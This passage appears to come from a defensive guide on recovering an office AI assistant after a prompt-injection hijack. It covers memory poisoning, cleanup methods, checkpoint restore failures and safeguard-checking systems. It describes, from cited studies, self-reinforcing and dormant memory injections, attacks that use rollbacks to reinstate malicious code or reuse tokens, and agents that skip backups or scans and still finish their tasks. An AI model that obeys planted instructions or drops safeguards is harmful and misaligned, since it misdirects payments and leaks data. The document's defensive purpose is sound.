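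Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm responsible for personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the owner became aware of the breach on Wednesday at 15:00, the report is due by Saturday at 15:00. The firm must also inform the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them is high. It can send the authority further details later, so a missing reply from the second agent's operator doesn't justify delaying the first report.

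The owner has to judge whom to contact individually. Over 54 hours the rule may have copied hundreds of messages, most of them newsletters and meeting times, and if the owner warned every sender, the few warnings that matter would be easy to miss. The owner could start with people whose bank details, passwords, health information or identity documents were in the mail or the folder. If the storage provider can't tell whether anyone opened the files, the owner should say so in the notice, and the people named in the files should take the same precautions as if someone had.

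## Removing poisoned memory and instructions

The office assistant stays suspended while the owner waits for replies from the bank and the second agent's operator. Its memory still contains the false account number for the supplier. The owner has to remove that number, and anything else the attacker left there, before restarting the assistant.

### Where malicious content survives a restart

A restart clears the model's context but not the agent's persistent state. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) defines this state by function, not file name. An owner who looks only in a folder named "memory" will miss some of it.

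| Place | Effect on later sessions | Possible example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | The harness adds them to the model's input, always or when they seem relevant | The supplier note |
| Summaries | They condense older notes and can mix false facts with true ones | A digest that includes the false account number |
| Instruction and persona files | They set the agent's role, its rules and its assumptions about the owner | A new line allowing payments without approval |
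| Configuration | It controls how the agent runs | A higher payment limit |
| Skills | The agent follows them for a certain kind of task | An altered procedure for paying invoices |
| Tool descriptions | The model relies on them when choosing a tool | A hidden instruction from a tool's provider |
| Saved sessions | Reopening one brings back the whole conversation | Monday's session, including the malicious email |
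| Scheduled jobs | They start the agent without the owner | The weekly job |

The owner has found the supplier note and the weekly job, but still has to check the other places.

An attacker can also do harm by removing information. Chen and colleagues count deletions as attacks, along with permission changes that stop the agent from reading a file. Some agents treat an unreadable file as if it didn't exist and use their default settings. If the assistant deleted a rule on Monday that payments over 1,000 euros need approval, a search for suspicious text won't reveal the deletion. A change can also be as small as one digit of an account number. Comparing each file with a copy from before Monday is therefore safer than reading it for anything odd.

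Monitoring software can list the files that changed, but it is poor at identifying malicious changes because agents also rewrite their own memory during normal work. Chen and colleagues tested nine detection methods on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs of a small test agent. AIDE, a program that compares files before and after a session, flagged 52 of the attacks but also 32 of the ordinary runs. A decision tree wrongly flagged only 3 ordinary runs, but it could assess only 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those. The owner therefore still needs the ledger, which links each stored item to the text it came from.

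Good behaviour also doesn't show that an agent's memory is clean. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 hosted models in a simulated office where a document contained a disguised instruction to send copies of email to an outsider. When the task was to draft an email, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they also sent hardly any email. When a follow-up task supplied the content and told them to send it, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. This is exploratory work by a single author with simulated tools, so the rates may not carry over to real offices, but it shows that a stored instruction can stay dormant until a task triggers it.

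### Why telling the agent to stop is not enough

Restarting the assistant and telling it to ignore the supplier's new account number may not be enough if the number is still in its memory. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of correction on agents whose memory contained an instruction to use a risky tool instead of a safe one. After an agent used the risky tool, the researchers corrected it in the conversation and gave it more tasks. The agent went back to the risky tool in every trial, with all three models and both agent frameworks tested.

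The correction failed because it didn't change the stored instruction. Whenever a later task seemed related, the harness retrieved that instruction and gave it to the model again. The researchers ran this test as one continuous conversation, so a new session could not have erased the correction and caused the relapse.

The models tested (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) date from 2025, and newer ones may follow corrections better. The agents' system prompt told them to give stored preferences priority over default guidelines, but this instruction probably doesn't explain the result. In a separate test of the original hijack, the attack still succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time without that instruction. Labelling the risky tool as harmful made no difference, and hiding the malicious entry among 100 harmless ones lowered the success rate only slightly, to 92–100 per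 cent.

Some malicious entries also lead the agent to store the attacker's text again during later, unrelated work. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested these self-reinforcing injections in two kinds of memory. A sliding-window memory keeps only the most recent material, so an ordinary injection disappears once enough new text has arrived, but the self-reinforcing injection was still there in every round of the test. A retrieval memory keeps everything and looks up the entries most relevant to the current task. In this memory, the self-reinforcing attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious.

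An owner who deletes one such entry may leave hundreds behind, and even one remaining entry could produce more. The copy counts come from an extreme case, though, because the researchers first gave the agent 300 tasks designed to lead it to the attacker's page. The office assistant read one email, so it might have only one false note, but the owner can't assume that.

Condensing the memory does not reliably clean it either. Xu and colleagues had a model summarise each conversation before storing it. The malicious instruction still reached memory in 61 to 64 per cent of trials, compared with 97 to 100 per cent without summarising, and the attack worked every time the instruction was stored. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded in about 77 per cent of rounds when the agent stored its raw history and in at most about 15 per cent when it stored lessons drawn from that history.

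A harness can try to limit the influence of memory by storing the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and telling the model that the rules take priority. When Xu and colleagues tested this, the attack's success rate fell to 2.8 per cent in the best combination of model and framework but stayed at 100 per cent in the worst. Leong instead removed the tool that agents use to recall stored facts, which stopped the attack in eight of nine locally run models. But three models on a hosted service retrieved the original malicious document from the agent's document store and derived the instruction from it again, leaking data in 32.5 to 97.5 per cent of runs.

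For the office assistant, the original document is Monday's email. Before cleaning the memory, the owner should move that email from the mailbox to a place the assistant can't read. The owner should also delete the weekly job, which could otherwise write the false note again.

### Wiping everything

The simplest repair is to delete all of the agent's persistent state and set the agent up again from scratch. This removes even the poisoned notes that nobody has found, so the owner doesn't have to work out which entries are malicious. The deletion should wait until the memory has been copied as evidence, which the owner did on Wednesday afternoon.

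A wipe removes the attacker's text only from the places it covers, and a "clear memory" button will often delete the stored notes but leave the instruction files, skills and scheduled jobs. If the attacker planted one of those jobs, it may later start the agent and put the attacker's text back.

A wipe also deletes everything useful the assistant had learned, such as which client wants invoices on the first of the month. Some of the deleted notes may have been protective. An assistant that had stored "ask before paying a new supplier" won't ask unless somebody puts the rule back.

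This loss may be bearable for a small office. If the assistant had 40 notes, a person could read the saved copy in under an hour and re-enter the ones that match the firm's own records. The same check would take days for an agent with 3,000 notes, so researchers have looked for more selective repairs.

### Restoring a backup

Restoring a saved copy from before the hijack keeps the older notes and removes all the newer ones, good and bad. This works only if a good copy still exists, and a hijacked agent that can write to its own backups may be able to delete them.

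Chen and colleagues compared backups owned by the agent's user account with backups owned by a separate account that the agent couldn't write to. Both kinds restored the agent's files after ordinary corruption, but only those in the separate account survived when the attack also destroyed any backups it could reach. In a further test, these protected backups restored the exact contents after all eight attacks tried, and the restored files worked.

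In these tests, the researchers knew which backup was clean. How to choose one after a real attack remains an unsolved problem. A recent copy may already contain the malicious entry, but restoring an older one loses more of the agent's legitimate work. In the office case, the first malicious influence recorded in the ledger was at 09:00 on Monday, so Sunday's backup looks safe. If the attacker had also planted something through an email before that backup, restoring it would bring the malicious content back.

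Chen and colleagues also measured how much legitimate state a rollback might lose. In 236 ordinary sessions, the agent typically changed one item of persistent state per session, with averages from 0.15 to 2.09 items depending on the type of work. They did not extend these figures to longer periods, so it is unclear how much an agent would lose over three days. Restoring only the memory can also make it inconsistent with the agent's other records.

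#### Finding a clean restore point

*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the choice easier by saving the agent's state after every request. The system records a digital fingerprint of each copy in a ledger on separate, protected servers. Before the agent starts a new request, a guard program checks that the current state matches the latest fingerprint. If it doesn't, the agent can't proceed.

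This check guards against direct tampering with the files, including replacing them with an old but genuine copy. In one test, an attacker restored a memory file that approved an outside code-review service, although the organisation had since banned that service for confidential work. The new system refused to run in all 10 trials. Five other published defences let the agent send the confidential material in at least 7 of 10. One of them signed each memory entry, but this didn't stop the attack because the old entries also had valid signatures.

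The guard doesn't stop an ordinary prompt injection, because the agent makes the change in the normal way and the ledger records it as authorized. To recover, an auditor searches the saved history for the first step at which unwanted text entered the state, and the system restores the last copy from before that step. The system also closes the old ledger permanently, so nobody can resume the poisoned session by mistake. In the office case, the owner would have to lock or delete Monday's saved session to get the same protection.

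In ten recovery trials, the agent read a software notice containing an injected instruction. The auditor, a language model called GPT-6 Astra, identified the correct step in all ten trials and raised no alarm in ten clean sessions. All ten recoveries succeeded. The recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds, including 1.61 seconds to check the ledger's servers. That figure doesn't include the audit or the time it takes someone to notice an attack.

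Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent, and all ten trials used the same attack. Each session also had only five recorded steps, while an auditor would have far more to read after 54 hours of office work. The auditor was looking for instructions that departed from the intended ones, but the supplier note looks like an ordinary fact. Even a careful reader would have to compare its account number with the contract to discover that it is false.

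Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier malicious step may have gone unnoticed and that the rollback discards any legitimate updates made after the restore point. The system also restores only the state it tracks, such as instructions, tool descriptions, conversations and selected notes. In another ten trials, the attacker changed an ordinary working file, which the system doesn't track. Recovery removed the injected text from the agent's state each time, but an owner would still have to clean the file to keep the agent from reading the text again.

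### Revoking selected entries and rebuilding the rest

Wiping the memory and restoring a backup both remove good entries along with bad ones. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, proposes a more precise repair for agents whose memory system records which earlier items each new item came from. These records form a graph like the one the investigator used for the ledger. The repair has five steps:

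1. Someone marks the suspicious roots, such as the assistant's reading of Monday's email.
2. The program follows the records forward to find every stored memory and summary that descends from a root.
3. It revokes these items, so that later sessions can't load them.
4. Where a revoked item also drew on clean material, the program repeats the step that wrote it, using only the clean inputs.
5. If it can't separate the clean inputs from the rest, it rolls the whole memory back to an earlier checkpoint and repeats the later steps from there.

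The fourth step only rewrites memory, so it can't repeat an email or a payment.

Uyar's main proposition is that the repaired memory no longer depends on the suspicious roots, provided that four conditions hold:

- One session can influence a later one only through stored items that the system tracks.
- The records of where those items came from are complete.
- The marked roots include all the real ones, though they may include harmless ones as well.
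- Repeating a write step with the same clean inputs always gives the same result.

If the records are complete, revoking every descendant cuts every path from the roots to later sessions, and the rebuilt items have only clean inputs. If a link is missing or a root is unmarked, this no longer holds, because the program could leave a malicious note in place or even use it as a clean input.

Language models don't strictly meet the last condition, but this probably matters less here than when rerunning a whole task. A summary that a model rebuilds from clean emails can't contain an account number that appears in none of them, except by coincidence. But the new summary might leave out a detail from the old one, so a person should compare the two.

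#### How well it worked

Uyar tested the method on eight tasks with four sessions each. The attacker's text entered the agent's memory in the first session, and the agent gathered harmless facts in the second. After the repair, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent could use the harmless facts. To make the results exactly repeatable, Uyar ran the agent on fixed rules rather than a live language model. These are the results for attacks that used explicit instructions:

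| Method | Did the attack still work? | Score for harmless facts | Extra model calls, retrieval memory | Extra model calls, summary memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Full wipe | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the roots | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoking without rebuilding | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Every repair ended the attack, so the methods differ in what they kept and how much work they took. One task, about travel expenses, shows why revoking items without rebuilding them loses so much. The agent had stored a malicious note pointing to a restricted file and a harmless fact about a contractor's meal allowance. Selective replay revoked four items and repeated two write steps, which restored the allowance without the malicious note.

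Even with no repair, the remaining sessions took eight calls, so on retrieval memory selective replay added one call and rollback added nine. On summary memory, selective replay had no advantage because each summary builds on the one before. The program could not separate the clean inputs and fell back on a full rollback every time.

Uyar then tried two of the tasks with retrieval memory and a live model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The attack continued in all six runs without repair and stopped in all six with selective replay, where the agent also remembered the harmless facts. This is encouraging, but it covers only two tasks, and six successes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 40 per cent.

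This paper has a single author. Its tests supplied the suspicious roots, usually one malicious file, which an owner would first have to find. The paper also included stealthier attacks, but these mostly faded without any repair, so they show little about how well the method works. Live runs with summary memory were unstable.

Selective replay would also save little in the office case compared with restoring Sunday's backup. The supplier note was in the input of nearly every model call since Monday, so the program would have to revoke and rebuild almost everything the assistant has stored since then. The method is most useful when an agent retrieves only a few entries for each task and the harness records which ones.

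### Weakening entries without deleting them

The repairs so far need a person or program to decide which items are bad. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, describe DREAM, a program that gradually reduces the influence of suspicious entries without deleting any of them. It is for retrieval memories, which usually rank entries by how similar they are to the current task. DREAM gives each entry a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, and ranks it by

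score = *w* × similarity.

An entry with a weight near 0 will rarely rank high enough for the agent to see it. To set the weights, DREAM represents each entry as a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. It then adds a little random noise and measures how well the entry keeps its original position compared with the rest of the memory. DREAM treats entries that score well below average as suspicious.

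In each round, DREAM multiplies the weight of a suspicious entry by e^(−*λ*), where *λ* grows with the entry's record of suspicion and shrinks if the entry has been useful in past tasks. With the settings for one test agent, an entry with a suspicion score of 0.1 and no record of usefulness would lose about 55 per cent of its weight per round. Stable entries with a good record regain weight. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if DREAM deleted the entry, because a harmless entry can recover.

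DREAM's results are mostly strong. For a health-records agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, it reduced the success rate of one attack from 100 to 2.14 per cent and raised the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 71 to 85 per cent. For a question-answering agent, it reduced the success rate of a different attack from 91 to 12 per cent, but simply having a language model audit the memory reduced it to zero.

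The method may also be sensitive to small design choices. Removing one of the three parts of its suspicion measure let the attack on the health-records agent succeed 77 per cent of the time. Removing a second part as well brought the rate back down to 2.14 per cent, which is hard to explain if each part adds useful evidence.

DREAM would probably work poorly on the supplier note. Two notes that differ only in an account number have almost the same vector, so the program has little basis for telling the false one from the real one. The false note might even look useful, because Monday's payment went through without an error. Liu and colleagues also assume that malicious entries make up only a small fraction of the memory, which might not hold for an attack that keeps copying itself.

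Lowering the weight of the false note also leaves the account number in storage. Another program could still read it, or the assistant could find it with an exact search for the supplier's name. When a note contains bank details and one mistake costs thousands of euros, the owner should delete it. Lowering weights makes more sense as a temporary measure for a large memory in which nobody has yet identified the malicious entries.

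### Repairing the supplier note and a summary of it

Suppose that on Tuesday evening the assistant also condensed its recent notes into a summary with three claims: one client wants invoices on the first of the month, the accountant is away until Monday, and the supplier has a new bank account. The first two came from genuine emails, and the third came from the false note.

| Repair | Supplier note | Tuesday's summary | What the owner loses |
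|---|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | Removes it | Removes it | All the assistant's genuine notes |
| Sunday's backup | Removes it | Removes it | Genuine notes since Sunday |
| Selective replay | Revokes it | Rebuilds it from the two genuine emails | Little, if the records are complete |
| Weakening | Keeps it, perhaps with a lower weight | Raises or lowers all three facts together | Possibly the use of the two genuine facts |

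Deleting only the note would leave the false account number in the summary. The assistant could then rely on its own summary and pay the attacker, with no sign that the number came from a stranger's email.

A text search for the account number will find both items if the summary repeats the number in full. But the assistant might have written only "use the supplier's new account from now on". To find that sentence, the owner has to trace the summary back to the note through the memory log, or read everything the assistant stored after Monday at 09:00.

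An ordinary office product is unlikely to keep records detailed enough for selective replay. The owner can get nearly the same result by restoring Sunday's backup and adding the two genuine facts by hand from the original emails. If there is no backup beyond the assistant's reach, a full wipe is safer than trying to pick out the bad notes. Either way, the owner should enter the supplier's account number from the signed contract, or leave it out of the assistant's memory and have the payment tool look it up in the firm's corrected supplier list.

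The assistant shouldn't do any of this work, because the false notes would influence its judgement. A person, or a separate program with its own credentials, should make the changes and then check the stored files directly, all while the assistant stays suspended. Asking the assistant about the false account is a much weaker check, since it may retrieve the note for one question and not another.

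### Cleaning other agents' memory

The second agent may have stored part of the task it received on Monday. The owner can't open that agent's memory, so its operator has to repair it. To trace the task forward, the operator needs the task's time, identifier and full text, along with the false account number and the outside addresses from the malicious email. The operator would then treat the task as a suspicious root in its own records.

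Anything the second agent sent back may also be malicious. If the assistant stored the reply, that entry belongs on the owner's list too. The owner and the operator should keep both agents suspended until both memories are clean, so that neither can pass the false fact back to the other.

The risk is greater when several agents use the same memory store. Leong suggests that one model could store a malicious instruction without acting on it, and another could then read it and act on it. This is plausible, but the experiments did not demonstrate it. One thorough clean-up of the shared store may be enough if no agent keeps a private copy.

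There is little evidence on repairing several agents at once. Liu and colleagues tested DREAM on a group of cooperating agents after an attacker had planted false information. The group completed 93 per cent of its tasks with DREAM, 90 per cent with a language-model auditor and 71 per cent with neither. Having some kind of check therefore seems to matter more than which method is used. Completing a task doesn't show that the false information has been removed, however.

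Tracing tasks outward from the assistant won't find every affected memory if the attacker had another way in, as in the AgentCorruption case. If the attacker could have used a stolen credential to change an agent's memory directly, the operator has to compare the whole memory with a protected backup.

### What the owner can claim after the repair

Residue is any malicious memory, instruction, credential or scheduled job that survives the clean-up. In persistent state, it is everything derived from the malicious email that nobody has found and repaired. Nobody can directly observe everything derived from the email. The owner knows only the part that someone has found and repaired, though tests before the restart may reveal more.

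The owner can therefore claim that the repair worked only for the descendants that someone found and tested. In the office case, the owner could write: "We removed the supplier note, Tuesday's summary and the weekly job, and checked that the assistant can no longer load them. We compared its instruction files, configuration and skills with Sunday's backup. We have not examined the second agent's memory."

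## How restoring an earlier state can cause new harm

Restoring an old copy of the office assistant's state removes the attacker's text, but it also removes the assistant's record of legitimate work done since the copy was saved. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint every morning. Monday's checkpoint is the last one from before the malicious email, so the owner restores it on Thursday. That checkpoint lists as unpaid a genuine invoice that the assistant paid on Tuesday, so the restored assistant pays it again.

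The restore correctly returned the list to its Monday state, but it didn't change the bank's records. If the owner approved the invoice the Friday before, the second payment may even look authorized, because the checkpoint also contains that approval, still marked as unused. The assistant may also answer Monday's and Tuesday's mail again. If the malicious email is still in the mailbox, the assistant will treat it as new.

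Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe the general problem. Let *C* be the part of the agent's internal state that a checkpoint covers, *U* the rest of its internal state, and *W* the outside world. During normal work, all three belong to the same moment. If the owner restores a checkpoint from time *c* at a later time *r*, the agent resumes from

*C* at time *c*, *U* at some other time, and *W* at time *r*.

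Restoring an assistant to an earlier state can leave a payment marked unpaid on its list after the bank has completed it, a combination that may never have existed before. Wu and colleagues call a recovery safe only if it preserves execution continuity, meaning that the approvals, test results and assumptions the agent carries across the restore fit a history that could have happened without a restore. The unpaid mark and the completed payment don't fit any such history.

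Many agent frameworks now offer checkpoints, but research on rollback is still sparse. *Always-On Agents* surveys 435 works, of which 27 have a rollback mechanism, all dating from 2025 or later. This count is an estimate. When two people independently labelled a sample of the works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines systems that restore a stored fact, systems that compensate for a half-finished task and systems that undo an outside effect such as a payment. The office owner most needs the last kind, which is the rarest according to the survey.

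### What a checkpoint covers

The agent framework LangGraph lets a developer arrange an agent's work as a graph of steps, called nodes, and saves a snapshot of the workflow's state after each round of nodes. The snapshot contains the messages so far, intermediate results and the nodes due to run next, but not the files the agent has edited or the programs it has started.

When a LangGraph workflow stops partway through a node, it resumes from the beginning of that node rather than from the line where it stopped, according to *Durable execution*, part of LangChain's documentation. If the node sends a payment and then fetches the receipt, a failure while fetching the receipt can therefore cause a second payment. LangChain advises developers to put each such operation in a separate task whose result LangGraph stores. In one mode, LangGraph saves each checkpoint while the next step is already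 running, so after a crash the latest checkpoint may be older than the agent's last action.

After each tool use, the coding agent Cline commits the current state of the project's files to a hidden repository, separate from the project's own version history. These checkpoints let users restore the files, the task history or both. After a hijack, restoring only the files leaves the hostile text in the task history, and restoring only the task history leaves the attacker's changes in the files. Restoring both still cannot undo a message the agent has sent, so the claim in Cline's documentation that with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero" may hold for file edits but does not hold for every action.

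Other tools differ in what they restore. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, restores the files but only the latest turn of the conversation. Google's Gemini CLI restores both the files and the conversation and then, according to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, proposes the original tool call again. If an owner goes back to just before a malicious edit, the program will offer to make the same edit. The owner can decline, but has to recognise the call as the attacker's.

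E2B, which runs agents in cloud sandboxes, saves much more in its snapshots, including a sandbox's whole file system, memory and running programs. This keeps everything inside the sandbox consistent. However, restoring a snapshot taken during the hijack window could also bring back a program the attacker had started. The mail service and the bank are still outside the snapshot. Wu and colleagues reviewed 12 systems of various kinds and found no general mechanism for rechecking everything outside the agent that its restored state depends on.

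### Five ways a correct restore can fail

A checkpoint may leave out something the agent needs. Suppose an agent checks a settings file for a new release and writes a note that the file is valid. The checkpoint includes the note but not the file. After a crash, the system restores the checkpoint and rebuilds the file from an old template. The agent then relies on its note and releases the unchecked settings.

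Even if a checkpoint covers both the agent's conversation and its files, a restore can bring them back from different moments. An agent might repair a vulnerable file, test it and record that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the repair, the agent can submit the vulnerable file as tested. Cline makes this easy to do by accident because it has separate options for restoring files and conversation.

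The outside world may also have changed since the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company and somebody then restores the checkpoint, the agent sends the next document to a former employee. Across their test runs, they found 1,357 phrases in saved state whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If Monday's checkpoint contains the plan "pay everything due today" and somebody restores it on Thursday, the assistant will pay a different set of invoices.

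A restored agent often repeats work, and the second run can go differently from the first. Suppose an agent runs a random selection of tests before each release. The first selection finds a fault, but the agent crashes before recording it. After the restore, the agent draws a different selection, misses the fault and releases the program. Anyone who can cause repeated restores gets repeated chances at a favourable result. For example, if an agent refuses a malicious injected instruction 98 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who forces 20 replays has about a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

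The office assistant's double payment is an example of an unrecorded external effect, in which the restore removes the agent's record of something that happened. Such an effect can also leave a working credential behind. For example, an agent might request a new access key from a cloud service and crash before recording the key's identifier. After the restore, it requests and receives a second key. The first key still works, but the agent has no record of it, so nobody will think to revoke it. In a hijack, that key would be residue even though the attacker never touched it.

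An agent can repeat or skip actions after recovery whether it records each action before or after taking it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record every time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically because it skipped an action that had never happened. Because the failures were deliberately timed, these rates don't measure how often a crash falls between the action and the record.

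Closing the gap requires support from the service that carries out the action. One common method is an idempotency key, a reference that stays the same when a program retries a request, so that the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. Because a language model may write a new reference each time, the harness could build the reference for a payment from the supplier's name and invoice number. A service may delete old references, so an owner restoring a checkpoint from several days ago should still check the bank statement for duplicate payments.

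### How often restores failed in tests

Wu and colleagues measured how common these failures are using 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests. Most tasks involved working in a command line, and the others involved databases or a simulated household. The researchers ran every task on five systems, all with the model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 runs. The fifth system was CrewAI, a framework that by default saves a checkpoint when a task is complete. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery function and looked for the five failures. They repeated the work after the checkpoint three times to detect any replay that took a different course.

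The table gives the percentage of each system's 347 runs in which they confirmed a failure.

| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent checkpoint | Changed outside world | Different replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86 | 0 | 29 | 66 | 5 |
| CrewAI | 95 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Hermes | 73 | 69 | 13 | 63 | 3 |
| Cline | 82 | 72 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | Under 1 |
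| All runs | 67 | 28 | 11 | 68 | 2 |

E2B saves the whole machine and had no failures of the first two types, so this approach evidently helps. Hermes and Cline save files and some of the conversation, but they can restore the two to different moments, which explains their many inconsistent checkpoints. CrewAI had no failures involving changes in the outside world, but Wu and colleagues attribute this to its checkpoints coming from the start of a task, before the agent had come to depend on anything outside.

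The study counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Many such differences would cause only a harmless error, so these figures don't mean that two thirds of restores are dangerous. However, the researchers picked 30 of the confirmed failures and built an attack on each, using a malicious skill, and all 30 attacks worked. They caution against ranking the systems by these results, because the systems save checkpoints at different times.

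For an office assistant, the 2 per cent figure for unrecorded effects is probably much too low. Few of the test tasks had lasting effects through an outside service, but an office assistant routinely sends mail and makes payments.

#### Three demonstrations

Wu and colleagues also built three complete attacks. In the first, Hermes followed an attacker's skill for preparing software releases. The agent removed malicious code from a project and ran a security check, which the cleaned project passed. A later step then failed, and the skill recommended a rollback. The rollback restored the malicious code but kept the passing result, so the agent released the infected project as verified.

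The second attack used Cline and two mailboxes, one for testing and one with real mail. The agent had permission to create a forwarding rule only in the test mailbox, and it created the rule there. It then selected the real mailbox for a harmless check, during which a tool the attacker controlled reported an error. The user restored the task history, and the agent created the rule again. But the mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so the rule began forwarding real mail.

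In the third case, a LangGraph agent sent an approved payment and asked the attacker's server for a receipt. The server returned an error before LangGraph had saved the result. When the agent resumed, it paid again under the same approval.

The attackers needed control of a skill, tool or server that the agent used, and they needed someone or something to start a restore, but none of them changed a checkpoint or broke the recovery software. Two of the attacks also required the user to choose a particular restore option. These requirements make the attacks harder to carry out against an agent in normal use, but an owner cleaning up after a hijack will probably restore something, and an attacker can plan for that.

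### Two rules for a restored agent

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that a restore must never cause an irreversible effect to happen again or make a used-up credential usable again. They reviewed problem reports for 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found that none of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

The researchers tested the first rule with a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number had already been used. After each transfer, they restored a checkpoint from just before it. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The duplicates aren't surprising, because the agent generated a random reference for every transfer, and an ordinary program that drew a new random number after a restore would have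 had the same problem. The result still shows that a bank's protection against duplicates can fail completely if the agent chooses the reference.

The second rule concerns single-use permissions. Zheng and colleagues imagine an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data. A manager approves the deletion, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no record of using it, so the employee tells it to delete another customer's data. In a small test, this reuse succeeded both times when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it refused every attempt.

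Two attempts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Zheng and colleagues also cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. Like the counter for limited-use tokens, the record must be kept where a restore can't change it, such as at the bank or in the payment tool. The owner should also cancel any approval saved in Monday's checkpoint.

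To enforce both rules, Zheng and colleagues designed ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier request, perhaps with a new reference number, ACRFence returns the old result without contacting the service. If the call differs in substance, for example by paying someone else, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier call and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. It also warns the agent when a credential has already served its purpose.

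This would stop the second payment of Tuesday's invoice, because the restored assistant would request the payment, receive Tuesday's confirmation and move on. But if the firm still owes a real supplier the 4,800 euros misdirected on Monday, the comparing model might treat the genuine payment as a repeat of the fraudulent one, since the name and amount are the same, and report the debt as settled. The owner should therefore mark the attacker's actions in the log before the assistant uses it. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence when they described it, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deliberately deceived.

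### When a protective tool is missing

Restoration may also leave some of an agent's tools disabled. On Wednesday the owner revoked the assistant's access to every service within reach, including some that may have protected the firm. One of these services might compare a payee's account number with the supplier list before each payment. If the owner reconnects the bank but forgets that service, the comparison will fail, and the assistant might pay without it to finish the job.

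In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when a protective step fails. They gave seven models 12 tasks, each with a safeguard, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a document before uploading it or checking access rights before querying a database. They made the protective tool fail temporarily in some runs, introduced faults at random in others, and left some runs free of faults.

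After a fault, the agent lost a protection in 41 of the 249 runs where faults targeted the protective tool, compared with 9 of the 247 runs with random faults. Part of this gap arises because agents didn't encounter faults equally often in the two sets of runs. In 39 of the 50 runs where a protection was lost, the agent still completed its task, so an owner who checked only the finished work would not have noticed the loss.

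Agents also worked without a required protection in 84 of 251 runs where everything functioned, so faults weren't the only cause. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a targeted fault it had gone without one from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its own. Some of the models tested are old, such as GPT-4o mini from 2024, so the overall rates may not apply to the model an owner uses today.

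The faults in this study were temporary, whereas a disabled tool fails every time. A second experiment, which raised the number of failures from one to two to three, gives some idea of the effect of repeated failure. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the number of runs that lost a protection rose from 7 to 16 to 20 out of 36, but Qwen Plus showed no such increase. In 68 runs, agents continued with the unprotected action even after a verification tool had confirmed that the protection was missing.

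#### Checking at the moment of effect

With ARGUS, the system Ma and colleagues propose as a remedy, the owner or developer writes down which conditions must hold before each sensitive action, so the safeguards don't depend on the agent remembering them. An upload, for instance, might need a successful scan and permission to send the file to that destination. The agent can choose different tools or change the order of its work, but the conditions stay the same.

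ARGUS ties the evidence for each condition to the exact thing it concerns. For example, a scan counts only for the scanned contents, so a file needs a new scan if the agent edits it afterwards. ARGUS can also test an agent's alternative plan on copies of the files. It would accept a plan that copies a file and then edits it, but reject one that edits first, because the copy would no longer preserve the original. ARGUS checks all the conditions again immediately before the real action, in case something has changed since the test.

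In a further experiment with 864 planned runs, Ma and colleagues observed 97 lost protections, all in the runs without ARGUS. A gate that refuses any action with an unmet condition should produce this result, so the number of tasks the agents still finished is more informative. When the protective tool failed and ARGUS only blocked the action, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also explained what was missing and suggested a safe alternative, the model completed 21 of 33.

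The researchers separately tested 112 scripted cases in which permissions had changed since the agent made its plan, such as when a permission had expired or the owner had withdrawn it. A version of ARGUS that relied on the permissions from the start of the session refused none of the final actions. A version that checked the current permission at the time of each action refused all 112 and still allowed legitimate work.

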